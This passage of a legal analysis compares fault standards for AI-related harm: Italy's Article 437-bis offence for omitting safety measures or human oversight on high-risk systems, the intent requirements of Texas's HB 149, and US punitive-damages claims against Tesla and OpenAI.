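Besides its national presumption of causation, Italy has made it a crime to leave a high-risk AI system without proper safety measures or human oversight and thereby put others in danger, even if nobody gets hurt. The crime is set out in Article 437-bis of the Italian Criminal Code, in force since 30 September 2026. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the article is part of Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, which also helps injured people to sue and regulates how the police use AI.

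### From factory equipment to software

The Italian government can write a legislative decree if Parliament first authorises it and sets guiding criteria. Parliament did so in Article 24 of its general law on AI, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). It called for offences, punishable for intent or negligence, that would cover failures to adopt safety measures for AI systems when those failures create a concrete danger. It also asked the government to clarify who should be liable, taking into account how much control a person actually had over the system.

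The cabinet approved a draft decree on 10 June 2026, sent it to Parliament for an opinion two weeks later, and adopted the final version on 4 August. In its explanatory report, included in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the government presents the decree as protecting individuals through criminal penalties for unlawfully making or using AI and compensation for people harmed by AI.

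The government placed the new offence directly after Article 437, the workplace-safety offence that prosecutors also used after the Turin fire. Article 437 covers intentionally failing to install safety equipment, as well as removing or damaging it. The sentence is six months to five years in prison, or three to ten years if an accident follows. Article 451 separately punishes some negligent omissions with at most one year in prison.

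Article 437-bis applies the same idea to software, but a prosecutor must also prove that the omission created a concrete danger, which the text of Article 437 does not require.

### What a prosecutor must prove

The draft covered anyone involved in designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using a high-risk system. Domani's summary of the offence now in force, *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia*, lists only the first four stages. Rinaldini's article on the new corporate offences, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), explains that the final version has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight. Developers and professional users such as hospitals therefore no longer face the same rules.

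The code does not define "high-risk", so courts must use the definition in the EU AI Act. A system can qualify if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale. It can also qualify through its use, for example in critical infrastructure, education or hiring. Some systems with a listed use are exempt because they pose no significant risk, but those that profile individuals are never exempt. As Rinaldini points out, a company's industry does not determine whether the systems it uses are high-risk. An ordinary manufacturer may use a high-risk system to screen job applicants, though a biased rejection would rarely endanger anyone's life or safety.

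In the draft, the missing measure could be technical or human. Technical measures, such as a robot's automatic stop when its camera fails, had to be suitable for preventing malfunctions or alterations. Human oversight might mean an operator who can understand a recommendation and reject it. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI*, a judge must assess whether the measure would guard against a typical kind of malfunction, and need not consider the exact one that occurred. A carmaker might therefore be responsible for failing to guard against misread images, even if nobody could have predicted that a particular reflection would confuse the car. This partly answers Giannini and Kwik's question about how precisely a defendant must be able to foresee an accident.

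The danger must be real, and the omission must have caused it. A company does not commit the offence merely by keeping poor records or skipping a registration.

A second offence covers people who alter a high-risk system, such as an outsider who tampers with the software that controls a power station. It requires intent and a concrete danger. According to Rinaldini, the government added it so that people who actively manipulate a system would not escape punishment.

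The final decree treats danger to the public more leniently than the draft did.

| Conduct and danger | Draft of June 2026 | Final decree |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: danger to life or an individual's safety | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Omission: danger to public safety | 2 to 8 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Omission: danger to the security of the State | 2 to 8 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Alteration: danger to life or an individual's safety | 2 to 6 years | 2 to 6 years |
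| Alteration: danger to public safety | 3 to 10 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Alteration: danger to the security of the State | 3 to 10 years | 3 to 10 years |

### Intending a danger without intending harm

Intent in Italian law includes dolus eventualis, but what a defendant must intend depends on the offence. Murder requires intent to cause a death, whereas Article 437-bis requires intent as to the omission and, on the most natural reading, the resulting danger. A manager can therefore intentionally commit the Article 437-bis offence while trusting that everyone will survive.

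The Joint Sections did not want intentional killing to become a crime of creating danger, but Article 437-bis is openly such a crime. This would matter to a chief executive in Espenhahn's position. If an executive knows that a system lacks a necessary safeguard, sees that people are in danger as a result and carries on because the repair is expensive, they have the required intent. A court does not have to ask whether the executive also accepted that someone might die.

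The distinction between dolus eventualis and conscious negligence now depends on the defendant's attitude to the danger. An executive who realises that a missing safeguard may endanger people, and accepts this, acts with dolus eventualis. One who trusts that something else, such as a trained operator, will keep people safe is consciously negligent. Judges could adapt the ThyssenKrupp indicators to decide between the two.

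The better view is that a defendant must at least have accepted the danger. The danger makes the omission serious enough to punish, and Rinaldini treats it as an element of the offence. A prosecutor might argue instead that the danger is an "objective condition of punishability", which some Italian offences have. This is an event that must occur before a court can punish someone but that the offender need not have intended. If the danger were such a condition, intent would only need to cover the omission.

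The separate rule for professional users may require a stricter form of intent. Italian courts interpreted the word "intentionally" in the former offence of abuse of office as excluding dolus eventualis. If they interpret this rule the same way, a hospital director would commit the offence only by leaving out human oversight on purpose. A director who only suspected it was missing and accepted that would not be guilty.

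### Gross negligence without finished standards

The draft also punished gross negligence, but reduced the sentence by one sixth to one third. For a danger to life, the sentence would range from eight months to four years and two months, compared with a maximum of one year for negligent omissions under Article 451.

It is unclear whether the final decree kept the rule that gross negligence is enough. NT+ Diritto and Studio Cataldi's *IA* give the decree's penalties without mentioning what fault the offence requires. Two things suggest that the rule survived. Article 24 had called for offences of negligence as well as intent, and Rinaldini, who took account of the changes the government announced in August, still describes gross negligence as punishable. If the government did remove the rule, the offence requires intent, because Italian law punishes a serious offence committed through negligence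 only under an express provision.

The table shows how the draft would have treated a developer's managers who left out a necessary safeguard.

| The managers' view of the danger | Fault | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| They knew that people were in danger | Dolus directus | Full sentence |
| They thought people might be in danger and accepted this | Dolus eventualis | Full sentence |
| They saw the possibility but, very carelessly, trusted another protection | Conscious gross negligence | Reduced sentence |
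| They never considered the danger, and this was very careless | Unconscious gross negligence | Reduced sentence |
| They were careless, but not seriously so | Ordinary negligence, conscious or not | No offence |

Awareness of the risk does not determine whether negligence is gross. Managers who notice a risk and take sensible but inadequate precautions may be only ordinarily negligent, while managers who never run a test may be grossly negligent. Under the American Model Penal Code, a prosecutor charging someone with recklessly endangering another person must prove that the defendant consciously disregarded the risk. An Italian prosecutor relying on gross negligence would not have to prove this.

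Judges still have to decide what degree of carelessness is criminal. Rinaldini reports that the government took its threshold from medical law, citing Article 590-sexies of the Criminal Code. That article protects a health worker who harms a patient through lack of skill despite following suitable official guidelines, or good clinical practice where there are no guidelines. The Joint Sections ruled in 2018 that the worker is still liable for a gross error in carrying out the guidelines.

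The medical comparison does not fit AI well, because judges in medical cases can usually start from a guideline. The European standards meant to turn the AI Act's general duties into technical specifications are unfinished, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

Il Sole 24 Ore suggests that judges could adapt indicators from medical cases. They could consider whether the defendant designed, produced, sold or merely used the system, what testing took place, how new the technology was, and the circumstances of the case. Novelty could count for or against the defendant. A developer may have been unable to foresee a new kind of failure, but anyone who gives an unfamiliar system control over dangerous decisions has more reason to test it first.

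Without a finished standard, a judge could start with the developer's own plans and tests. Suppose a developer's safety plan allowed one dangerous error in 10,000 cases, but its tests found one in 200. Releasing the system without another safeguard would look grossly negligent to almost any expert. If experts disagreed about which test to use, and the developer made a defensible choice that turned out badly, its negligence would be ordinary at most. The cost of the missing measure should matter too, because leaving out a cheap alarm is harder to excuse than forgoing an expensive redesign.

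The unfinished standards would matter more if the final article is worded more narrowly than the draft. The draft referred to measures "suitable" for preventing malfunctions, and a judge can assess suitability without a rulebook. NT+ Diritto describes the final offence as omitting the measures "provided for" high-risk systems. If that is the legal test, defendants could argue that they did not omit a prescribed measure if the duty to adopt it had not yet taken effect.

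### Objections to the offence

In July 2026 industry representatives asked Parliament to revise the draft. They objected that it created new liability for anyone involved with a high-risk system, from its designers to its professional users, and wanted more legal certainty. The concern is fair, because a designer may finish work years before a hospital decides how many nurses should supervise the system. The separate rule for professional users meets part of the objection, but it does not specify which measures are enough for a designer.

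Picotti, a criminal law scholar, criticised Parliament for authorising new offences of intent and negligence without clear guiding criteria. The Italian constitution requires such criteria whenever Parliament delegates lawmaking to the government, so a defendant could ask a judge to refer the matter to the Constitutional Court. The government's lawyers could answer that Article 24 specified a kind of conduct and a resulting danger. But it did not specify which safety measures were necessary or how serious the negligence had to be. The government decided both, and it limited the offence to gross negligence, which Article 24 did not require.

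Rinaldini worries that judges could find gross negligence whenever something goes wrong, although even diligent companies can struggle to predict how a complex system will behave, and technical standards change quickly. Companies would then in effect face strict liability, contrary to the constitutional principle that criminal responsibility is personal, and the most cautious might leave the market.

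According to Rinaldini, the government argued in its explanatory report that criminal law should concentrate on breaches that can endanger interests of primary importance and leave aside other breaches of regulatory duties. It therefore limited the offence to high-risk systems and concrete dangers. These limits protect companies from prosecution for trivial breaches, but they don't make the offence much more predictable, because a judge will decide which measure was suitable only after a danger has appeared, when the right precaution may seem more obvious than it was beforehand.

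### Company policy and organisational failure

Decree 231/2001 makes a company liable when a senior manager or subordinate commits a listed crime in the company's interest or to its advantage. Legislative Decree 160 added Article 437-bis to the list through a new Article 25-vicies. It also added a 2025 offence of causing unjust harm by spreading deceptive deepfakes without the consent of the person shown.

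A company can gain an advantage from omitting safety measures even if the danger was bad for business. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* gives two examples: saving money on safety checks or staff, and reaching the market sooner. Outsourcing the technical work does not automatically protect the company that ordered it.

Il Sole 24 Ore expects cases of intent to focus on unlawful corporate policies, and cases of gross negligence on organisational failings. A board adopts an unlawful policy if it decides to sell a system without a necessary alarm because adding one would delay the launch. Having nobody responsible for reading test reports is an organisational failing.

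A company may escape liability if it had already adopted and applied a suitable compliance model, which is a set of internal rules and checks. Rinaldini advises companies to list their AI systems, work out which are high-risk, assign responsibility for each, and record their decisions and checks. A company with no high-risk systems may only need to document that conclusion. These records could also help a prosecutor by showing who read a warning and when.

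Under Article 8 of Decree 231, a company can be liable even if investigators cannot identify the individual offender. Rinaldini considers this especially important for AI because many people may develop, configure and supervise the same system. But somebody must still have committed the offence. It would be difficult to prove that an unknown manager accepted a danger, but easier to prove that whoever approved a release without any tests was grossly negligent. If the final article no longer covers gross negligence, Article 8 will help prosecutors much less.

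The draft set the company's fine at 600 to 1,000 "quotas". A court sets the value of each quota at about €258 to €1,549, depending on the company's finances, so the fine could range from about €155,000 to €1.55 million. The court could also suspend licences or bar the company from public contracts, subsidies and advertising, but the government chose not to let courts shut the business down. A large AI developer could easily pay such a fine. Losing public contracts might cost it more, especially if it sells mainly to hospitals or government departments.

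### Compensation

The decree's civil rules concern procedure, so claimants still need a legal basis for holding the defendant liable. The draft's preamble, in Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), refers to two in the Civil Code, both of which already put much of the burden of proof on the defendant. Article 2050 makes people liable for damage from dangerous activities unless they prove that they took all suitable precautions. Article 2051 makes people liable for damage caused by things in their custody unless they prove that it resulted from an unforeseeable outside event.

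A claimant can now ask a judge for access to technical documentation, including records of risk management and human oversight. If the defendant disobeys an order to produce it, the judge can consider this when deciding whether the claimant's allegations are true, as Studio Cataldi explains. This sanction seems weaker than the one in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, which would have presumed a breach of duty.

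The decree also introduces a presumption that a breach caused the damage, much like the one in the withdrawn directive. Claimants can sue in a court near their home and, if the company is insured, claim directly against its insurer, which can save them from waiting for the company to pay. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the draft also provided that complying with the AI Act does not in itself exclude liability, so a developer could meet every requirement of the Act and still have to compensate someone.

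### A triage system that nobody really checks

Suppose a private hospital buys an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. In the developer's tests, it ranked 1 in 200 emergencies as non-urgent. The instructions require a nurse to check every ranking, but the screen doesn't show the reasons for them. The hospital has cut its staff so much that the nurse has ten seconds for each patient and approves almost everything. The system gives a man having a heart attack a low ranking, and he waits three hours before a doctor notices him by chance and saves his life.

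The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The man's life was in concrete danger, so his survival does not rule out a conviction. The prosecutor would have to connect the danger to a missing measure, perhaps with evidence that a nurse with enough time and information would have recognised his symptoms.

The error rate would help show how important the check was. If the hospital treats 2,000 genuine emergencies a year, the system misranks about ten. If a proper check would catch eight of them, its absence leaves eight more patients in danger each year. The developer might answer that nurses without the system used to misrank 20, so patients are safer than before. This is a good reason to use the system, and it might persuade a judge that releasing it was not grossly negligent. It is a weaker excuse for omitting the check, which would have reduced the errors from ten to two.

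The developer's managers might have had reports from other hospitals that nurses were approving rankings without reading them. If the managers realised patients could be in danger and kept selling the system because a new screen would delay sales, they acted with dolus eventualis, even if they did not accept that anyone would die.

If the managers trusted nurses to catch the errors, they were at most negligent. A court might well find gross negligence if they had never watched a nurse use the screen, because they relied on an untested safeguard. If they had tested the check in several hospitals, found that it worked and warned customers about staffing, any remaining mistake would probably be ordinary negligence, and Article 437-bis would not apply.

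The hospital's director comes under the separate rule for professional users. The omission was intentional if the director abolished the check to save money on nurses, but not if the director believed that the check still worked and never looked. Under the draft, a court could have convicted the director of gross negligence in the second case, but the final decree seems to require intent. Il Sole 24 Ore suggests that users of AI systems may only have to check their suppliers, for example by requiring certificates and incident reports. Doing so should not protect a hospital that itself removed the human check.

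If the man had died, prosecutors could also have charged the developer's managers with negligent homicide, which requires only ordinary negligence. The managers who tested the check carefully but made a small mistake could therefore be guilty of an offence if a patient died, but not if he survived.

The hospital company could also be liable, because the staff cuts saved it money. A public hospital would probably not be liable, since Decree 231 excludes the State and public bodies that do not operate as businesses. Its director would still be personally liable.

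To seek compensation, the patient could ask a court for the developer's test results and the hospital's records of how nurses supervised the system. If these records showed a relevant breach, the court would presume that the breach had caused his injury, and he could claim directly from an insurer. He would still have to prove the injury itself, such as permanent damage to his heart. If he recovered fully, he might receive little compensation even though someone had committed a crime by endangering him.

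## Texas's requirement of intent

Texas requires a much higher degree of fault than Italy does, although its law carries no prison sentences. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its prohibitions for businesses all require intent in some form, and two of them require "sole intent". A company that releases an AI system knowing that it may hurt people will usually not violate these prohibitions.

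### The mental element of each prohibition

The table follows the enrolled text of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), which is the final version that both chambers passed.

| What the Act prohibits | Who must obey | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Everyone | Developing or deploying the system "in a manner that intentionally aims" to do so |
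| Impairing federal constitutional rights | Everyone | "Sole intent" to impair them |
| Discriminating unlawfully against a protected class | Everyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate; disparate impact is not enough "by itself" |
| Producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes | Everyone | "Sole intent" to produce or distribute them, or to help produce them |
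| Sexual text conversations in which the system imitates a child | Everyone | "Intentionally" developing or distributing such a system |
| Social scoring that may lead to unfair treatment | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying individuals from biometric data without consent, if this infringes their rights | Government bodies | The purpose of identifying a specific person |

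Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, whatever the reason for it.

HB 149 does not define intent. Under the Texas Penal Code, people intend a result if it is their conscious objective or desire, and being reasonably certain of it counts only as knowledge. Texas courts hearing civil injury claims use a wider definition, which also covers a result the person believed was substantially certain. The Act is a civil statute, so a judge could find reasons for either definition.

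The ban on encouraging self-harm is oddly worded, because the "manner" of developing or deploying the system must intentionally aim at the harm. The attorney general could argue that a chatbot was developed or deployed in a manner that aimed at suicide even if no person did. But Texas has no counterpart to the EU's test of effect, and the more natural reading is that somebody at the company must have wanted to encourage the harm.

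The rule on imitating children may be broader than it looks. If it requires only that a company intend to distribute the system, a company could break it whenever users coax an ordinary chatbot into the kind of conversation the rule covers, since companies nearly always distribute their products intentionally. A court could avoid that result by requiring that the company also intend the conversations.

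### Penalties and defences

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. When a consumer complains through the attorney general's website, the office can demand a description of the system's training data, performance measures, known limitations and safeguards. Before suing, the attorney general must send the company written notice and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies where necessary, the attorney general cannot sue.

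Otherwise a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each uncurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. A state licensing agency can add a penalty of up to $100,000 or revoke a licence, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended further action.

The Act does not explain which violations can be cured. A company can switch off a discriminatory system but cannot undo its intent to discriminate, so the attorney general might argue that no intentional violation can be cured. The company could respond that the 60-day cure period would then have almost no purpose.

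A company is not liable for someone else's prohibited use of its system, which protects developers in particular. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing or state guidelines. Discovery through internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, treats following the framework as a defence in itself, but the enrolled text also requires the company to have discovered the violation.

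These defences are hard to reconcile with a requirement of intent, because people do not normally need a test to find out what they intended, though an audit might reveal that one team had built a system in order to discriminate. The testing defence also does not expressly require a company to correct what it finds. Read literally, it would let a company discover illegal discrimination, continue it, and escape liability because it had run the test. A court would probably reject that reading, since the Act imposes daily penalties for continuing violations.

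The Act presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although none of its prohibitions requires reasonable care. The wording comes from an earlier bill that did require it.

### From reasonable care to intent

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed that bill, HB 1709, in December 2024, and the legislation database AGORA reproduces it as *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024). It covered high-risk systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers, distributors and deployers would have had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems every year and stop using any they had reason to know broke the rules. Small businesses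 would have been exempt.

HB 1709's prohibitions were also broader. Its ban on manipulation copied the EU's phrase "the objective or the effect" almost exactly. Its ban on sexual images covered any system "capable of producing" unlawful ones, which could have included most general image generators. HB 149 instead requires "sole intent", which excludes nearly all of those generators.

Driscoll's *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (2026) attributes the retreat to opposition from industry and the Trump administration's wish to promote innovation. Davis Polk links it to a presidential order of January 2025 against "unnecessarily burdensome" requirements for AI companies. Capriglione filed the narrower HB 149 in March, and the House adopted two sets of amendments in April, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025). One amendment replaced more than a page of the committee's draft with one sentence that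 protects constitutional rights only against a system built or used with the "sole intent" of impairing them.

Texas's narrower law may last longer. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state laws that require bias testing or force companies to alter truthful AI outputs. Driscoll thinks HB 149 avoids this danger because it forbids certain conduct rather than prescribing procedures. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* calls it "something of a middle path", since it covers a short list of harms but gives the attorney general broad powers to investigate them.

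### The states of mind that are not enough

Suppose a company's tests show that its chatbot encourages suicide in one out of every 50,000 conversations with distressed users. The managers don't want anyone to die, but they release the chatbot without a fix because a competitor is about to launch. An American prosecutor might well call that reckless. The release would not violate HB 149, because the managers did not aim to encourage suicide.

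Even if the managers had accepted that some users might die, they would not have had intent under Texas law, which requires a conscious objective. German law treats such acceptance as a form of intent called dolus eventualis, so the word "intent" covers less in Texas than in Germany.

If the chatbot has millions of such conversations, the managers know it will almost certainly encourage somebody. The attorney general could then rely on the wider civil definition of intent. The verb "aims" weakens this argument, because people do not normally aim at every consequence they consider certain.

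"Sole intent" excludes knowledge more clearly. A company may be certain that some customers will use its image generator to make unlawful deepfakes, but if it built the generator for advertising agencies, the deepfakes were not its only purpose. Even a company that wanted both kinds of customer could argue that it had two intents. A seller of an app that only makes unlawful images might argue that its sole intent was to make money. That argument should fail, because otherwise the ban would never apply to a business.

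One advantage of requiring intent rather than recklessness is that it is less likely to discourage testing. In Texas, a worrying test result rarely creates liability and may support a defence. But the Act also gives the company little reason to act on what it learns from the tests.

### A lender that keeps a biased model

In *Texas Enters the AI Sandbox with TRAIGA*, Vital and Clark (2025) imagine a financial start-up that faces a claim of intentional discrimination over its lending model. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people with similar incomes and repayment records apply to such a lender each year. Its model rejects 300 of the Black applicants and 180 of the white ones. An analyst traces most of the gap to the model's use of postcodes. Without them, the model would reject only 200 Black applicants, but extra defaults would cost the lender $50,000 a year. The managers read the analysis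 and keep the model.

Under HB 149, the attorney general would have to prove that the lender deployed the model with intent to discriminate. The gap alone is not enough, and the analysis showing that the managers knew about it probably isn't either. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for military veterans, which mostly benefited men, the US Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. The lender's managers kept the model in spite of its effect, to save money, so the lender would win if Texas courts apply the same test.

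The managers were more than reckless, since they were practically certain that the model would keep rejecting more Black applicants. So even knowledge (dolus directus of the second degree), which both traditions rank just below purpose, is probably not enough to violate the Texas ban on discrimination.

The result could change if there were an e-mail in which a manager welcomed the gap or proposed postcodes as a substitute for race. Such an e-mail would be evidence of purpose, which the court could consider together with the statistics. Saving $50,000 is an innocent explanation for keeping the postcodes, at least with regard to intent, but if removing them had cost nothing, a judge might suspect that the managers wanted the gap. Driscoll notes that courts must also construe the Act "broadly" to protect people, which is hard to reconcile with the clause on disparate impact.

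This lender is not a federally insured bank. If it were, it would count as compliant with the Act as long as it obeyed federal and state banking law.

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, would have treated the lender differently. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. The lender could have argued that the gap was not unlawful discrimination because postcodes helped it to predict defaults. If that argument failed, it would have struggled to show that ignoring the analyst was reasonable, because it knew about the problem and the fix cost only $500 for each rejection prevented. A lender that never looked for bias could also have broken the Colorado act, which required annual impact assessments, but it would be safe under HB 149.

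Colorado never applied that rule. Its legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in federal court. The attorney general then promised not to enforce the act while a replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026)). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites worries about overregulation and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, called the 2024 act "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

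The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it requires transparency and record-keeping when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The lender would then have to give Colorado applicants more information, but the law would not impose a general duty to close the gap. Other laws against discrimination in lending would still apply in both states.

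### Whether intent works when nobody can read the machine

HB 149 raises a problem of proof that *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) described well before Texas passed the law. American tests of intent depend on evidence of human behaviour. Lawyers can cross-examine people and read their letters, but a neural network spreads its decisions across thousands of artificial neurons and cannot explain them. Because its designers may not foresee what it will do, Bathaee concludes that its conduct also reveals little about their intent.

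Bathaee's argument applies to several kinds of test. Some laws against market manipulation require that a trader intended to move prices. A regulator cannot show that intent if a trading program whose owner told it only to make a profit learns by itself to move prices. Other tests examine a person's reasons for a decision, and a black-box system provides none to examine. Bathaee also expects the constitutional test of discriminatory intent to fail.

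Bathaee does not favour strict liability, arguing that people cannot take precautions against effects they cannot foresee. Bathaee also thinks that detailed transparency rules would burden new companies and might be impossible to meet, and proposes a sliding scale instead. If a system only assists a human decision, courts could mostly keep the existing tests. If it acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits people had placed on it and how carefully they monitored it. This is much closer to a negligence test than to the intent that Texas requires.

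One reply is that people leave evidence of their intent in the design. In *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024) argue that courts can examine design choices in discrimination cases, as they already do in product liability and copyright cases. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, finds human choices at every stage, from selecting data to testing and tuning. A judge could ask why the lender used postcodes, which alternatives it tried and why it rejected them. Bathaee accepts that e-mails and other documents often serve as circumstantial evidence of intent, and Vital and Clark expect internal documents to be "absolutely pivotal" under HB 149.

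The reply works well in the lender's case, because people can understand the analyst's report without understanding the model. But such documents more often prove what people knew, or how careless they were, than what they wanted. Bathaee's argument is stronger when a system learns to discriminate and nobody at the company notices. No document will show a discriminatory purpose then, because nobody had one. Better evidence would not help the attorney general, since the Act does not forbid what the company did.

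### Enforcement so far

Driscoll reported in June 2026 that nobody had faced a lawsuit or a penalty under HB 149 in its first six months. Part of the reason may be that the attorney general had until 1 September to put the complaint form online, and can use the Act's power to demand information only after receiving a complaint through that form.

The attorney general also has other laws that are easier to use. On 23 October 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His office alleged that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). HB 149 names both kinds of harm, yet Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists only two counts, one under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and one under a law protecting children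 online.

Paxton's office accused OpenAI of pursuing growth "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT". The accusation is that OpenAI knowingly ran a risk, but HB 149 would have required proof that it aimed to encourage suicide or violence. Under the deceptive-practices law, the state can instead argue that OpenAI misrepresented how safe its product was. Driscoll notes that this law requires less proof than HB 149.

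Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149, so its enforcement depends on one elected official's priorities. Paxton's successor will be Nathan Johnson, a Democrat who won the November election. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that the incoming attorney general and governor have pledged more industry regulation and consumer protection. Johnson can enforce the Act more actively, but only the legislature, which next meets in 2027, can remove the requirement of intent.

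## Conscious disregard in American lawsuits over Tesla and OpenAI

Texas requires intent for its AI prohibitions, but in most American civil suits a jury can award punitive damages if the claimant proves that the defendant consciously disregarded a known danger, a lower grade of fault that is close to recklessness in criminal law. Negligence alone normally brings only compensation. Punitive damages are added to that compensation and may be several times larger.

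In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages after a fatal crash. In California, a bereaved family and the state's attorney general have separately accused OpenAI of ignoring dangers it knew about.

### The fault that punitive damages require

Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for punitive damages. Intentional misconduct means that the defendant knew that its conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable, and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence is conduct so careless that it amounts to "conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's lives, safety or rights. The standard comes from criminal law. In 1959 the Florida Supreme Court held that punitive damages require the same degree of negligence as a manslaughter conviction.

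California requires malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages. Malice includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety, even if the defendant did not want to hurt anyone. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must usually show that an officer, director or managing agent had that state of mind or approved the conduct.

Most continental courts award only compensation. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment because it thought punishment belonged to the criminal courts. Italy has become more open to foreign punitive awards. In a 2017 case about Florida judgments over a defective motorcycle helmet, the Joint Sections of the Court of Cassation ruled that punitive damages do not automatically violate Italian public policy, but that the foreign law must make them foreseeable and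 limit their size.

The grade of fault still affects what a German company pays. The maximum regulatory fine is €10 million if a manager committed an intentional crime and €5 million if the crime was negligent, though authorities can exceed these limits to remove the company's profit from the offence. A liability insurer does not have to pay for harm the insured person caused intentionally, and dolus eventualis is enough for this exclusion to apply.

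### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot controls the car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

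On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, no American jury had previously held Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot. The jurors valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay its third, about $43 million. They also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial.

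The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, where it was less safe. In 2017, after another fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The plaintiffs also presented evidence of other Autopilot crashes, public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and Tesla's handling of the data from McGee's car.

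The recommendation and any similar earlier crashes could show that Tesla knew of the danger before 2019. Musk's statements could show that the company encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. The dispute over the data concerned what Tesla did after the crash, so it is weaker evidence of what anyone knew beforehand, although it may have made jurors angrier.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and increase its profit. Florida's standard jury instructions follow the state's definitions of intentional misconduct and gross negligence. Jurors do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show which evidence persuaded them, or whether they thought Tesla's managers had consciously disregarded the danger or had been indifferent to it.

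### Tesla's appeal

In August 2025, Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award (Tesla, 2025). It argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and that the evidence about the data, Musk and other accidents had unfairly prejudiced the jury. On punitive damages, Tesla argued that a reckless driver's crash did not by itself show that the company had "reckless disregard for human life", according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*.

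Tesla had some legal support. Earlier in 2025 a Florida appeals court had stopped the family of Jeremy Banner, who died in another Autopilot crash, from seeking punitive damages. The court relied partly on Tesla's warnings to drivers and its compliance with industry standards.

Judge Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla, lists the case as pending.

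The appeal judges could reduce the award in several ways. The table uses the jury's valuation of the losses, which Tesla also wants reduced.

| Possible result | Punitive damages | Tesla's total payment |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | about $243 million |
| A cap of three times Tesla's share of the compensation | about $128 million | about $170 million |
| A constitutional limit equal to Tesla's share | about $43 million | about $85 million |
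| No punitive damages | none | about $43 million |

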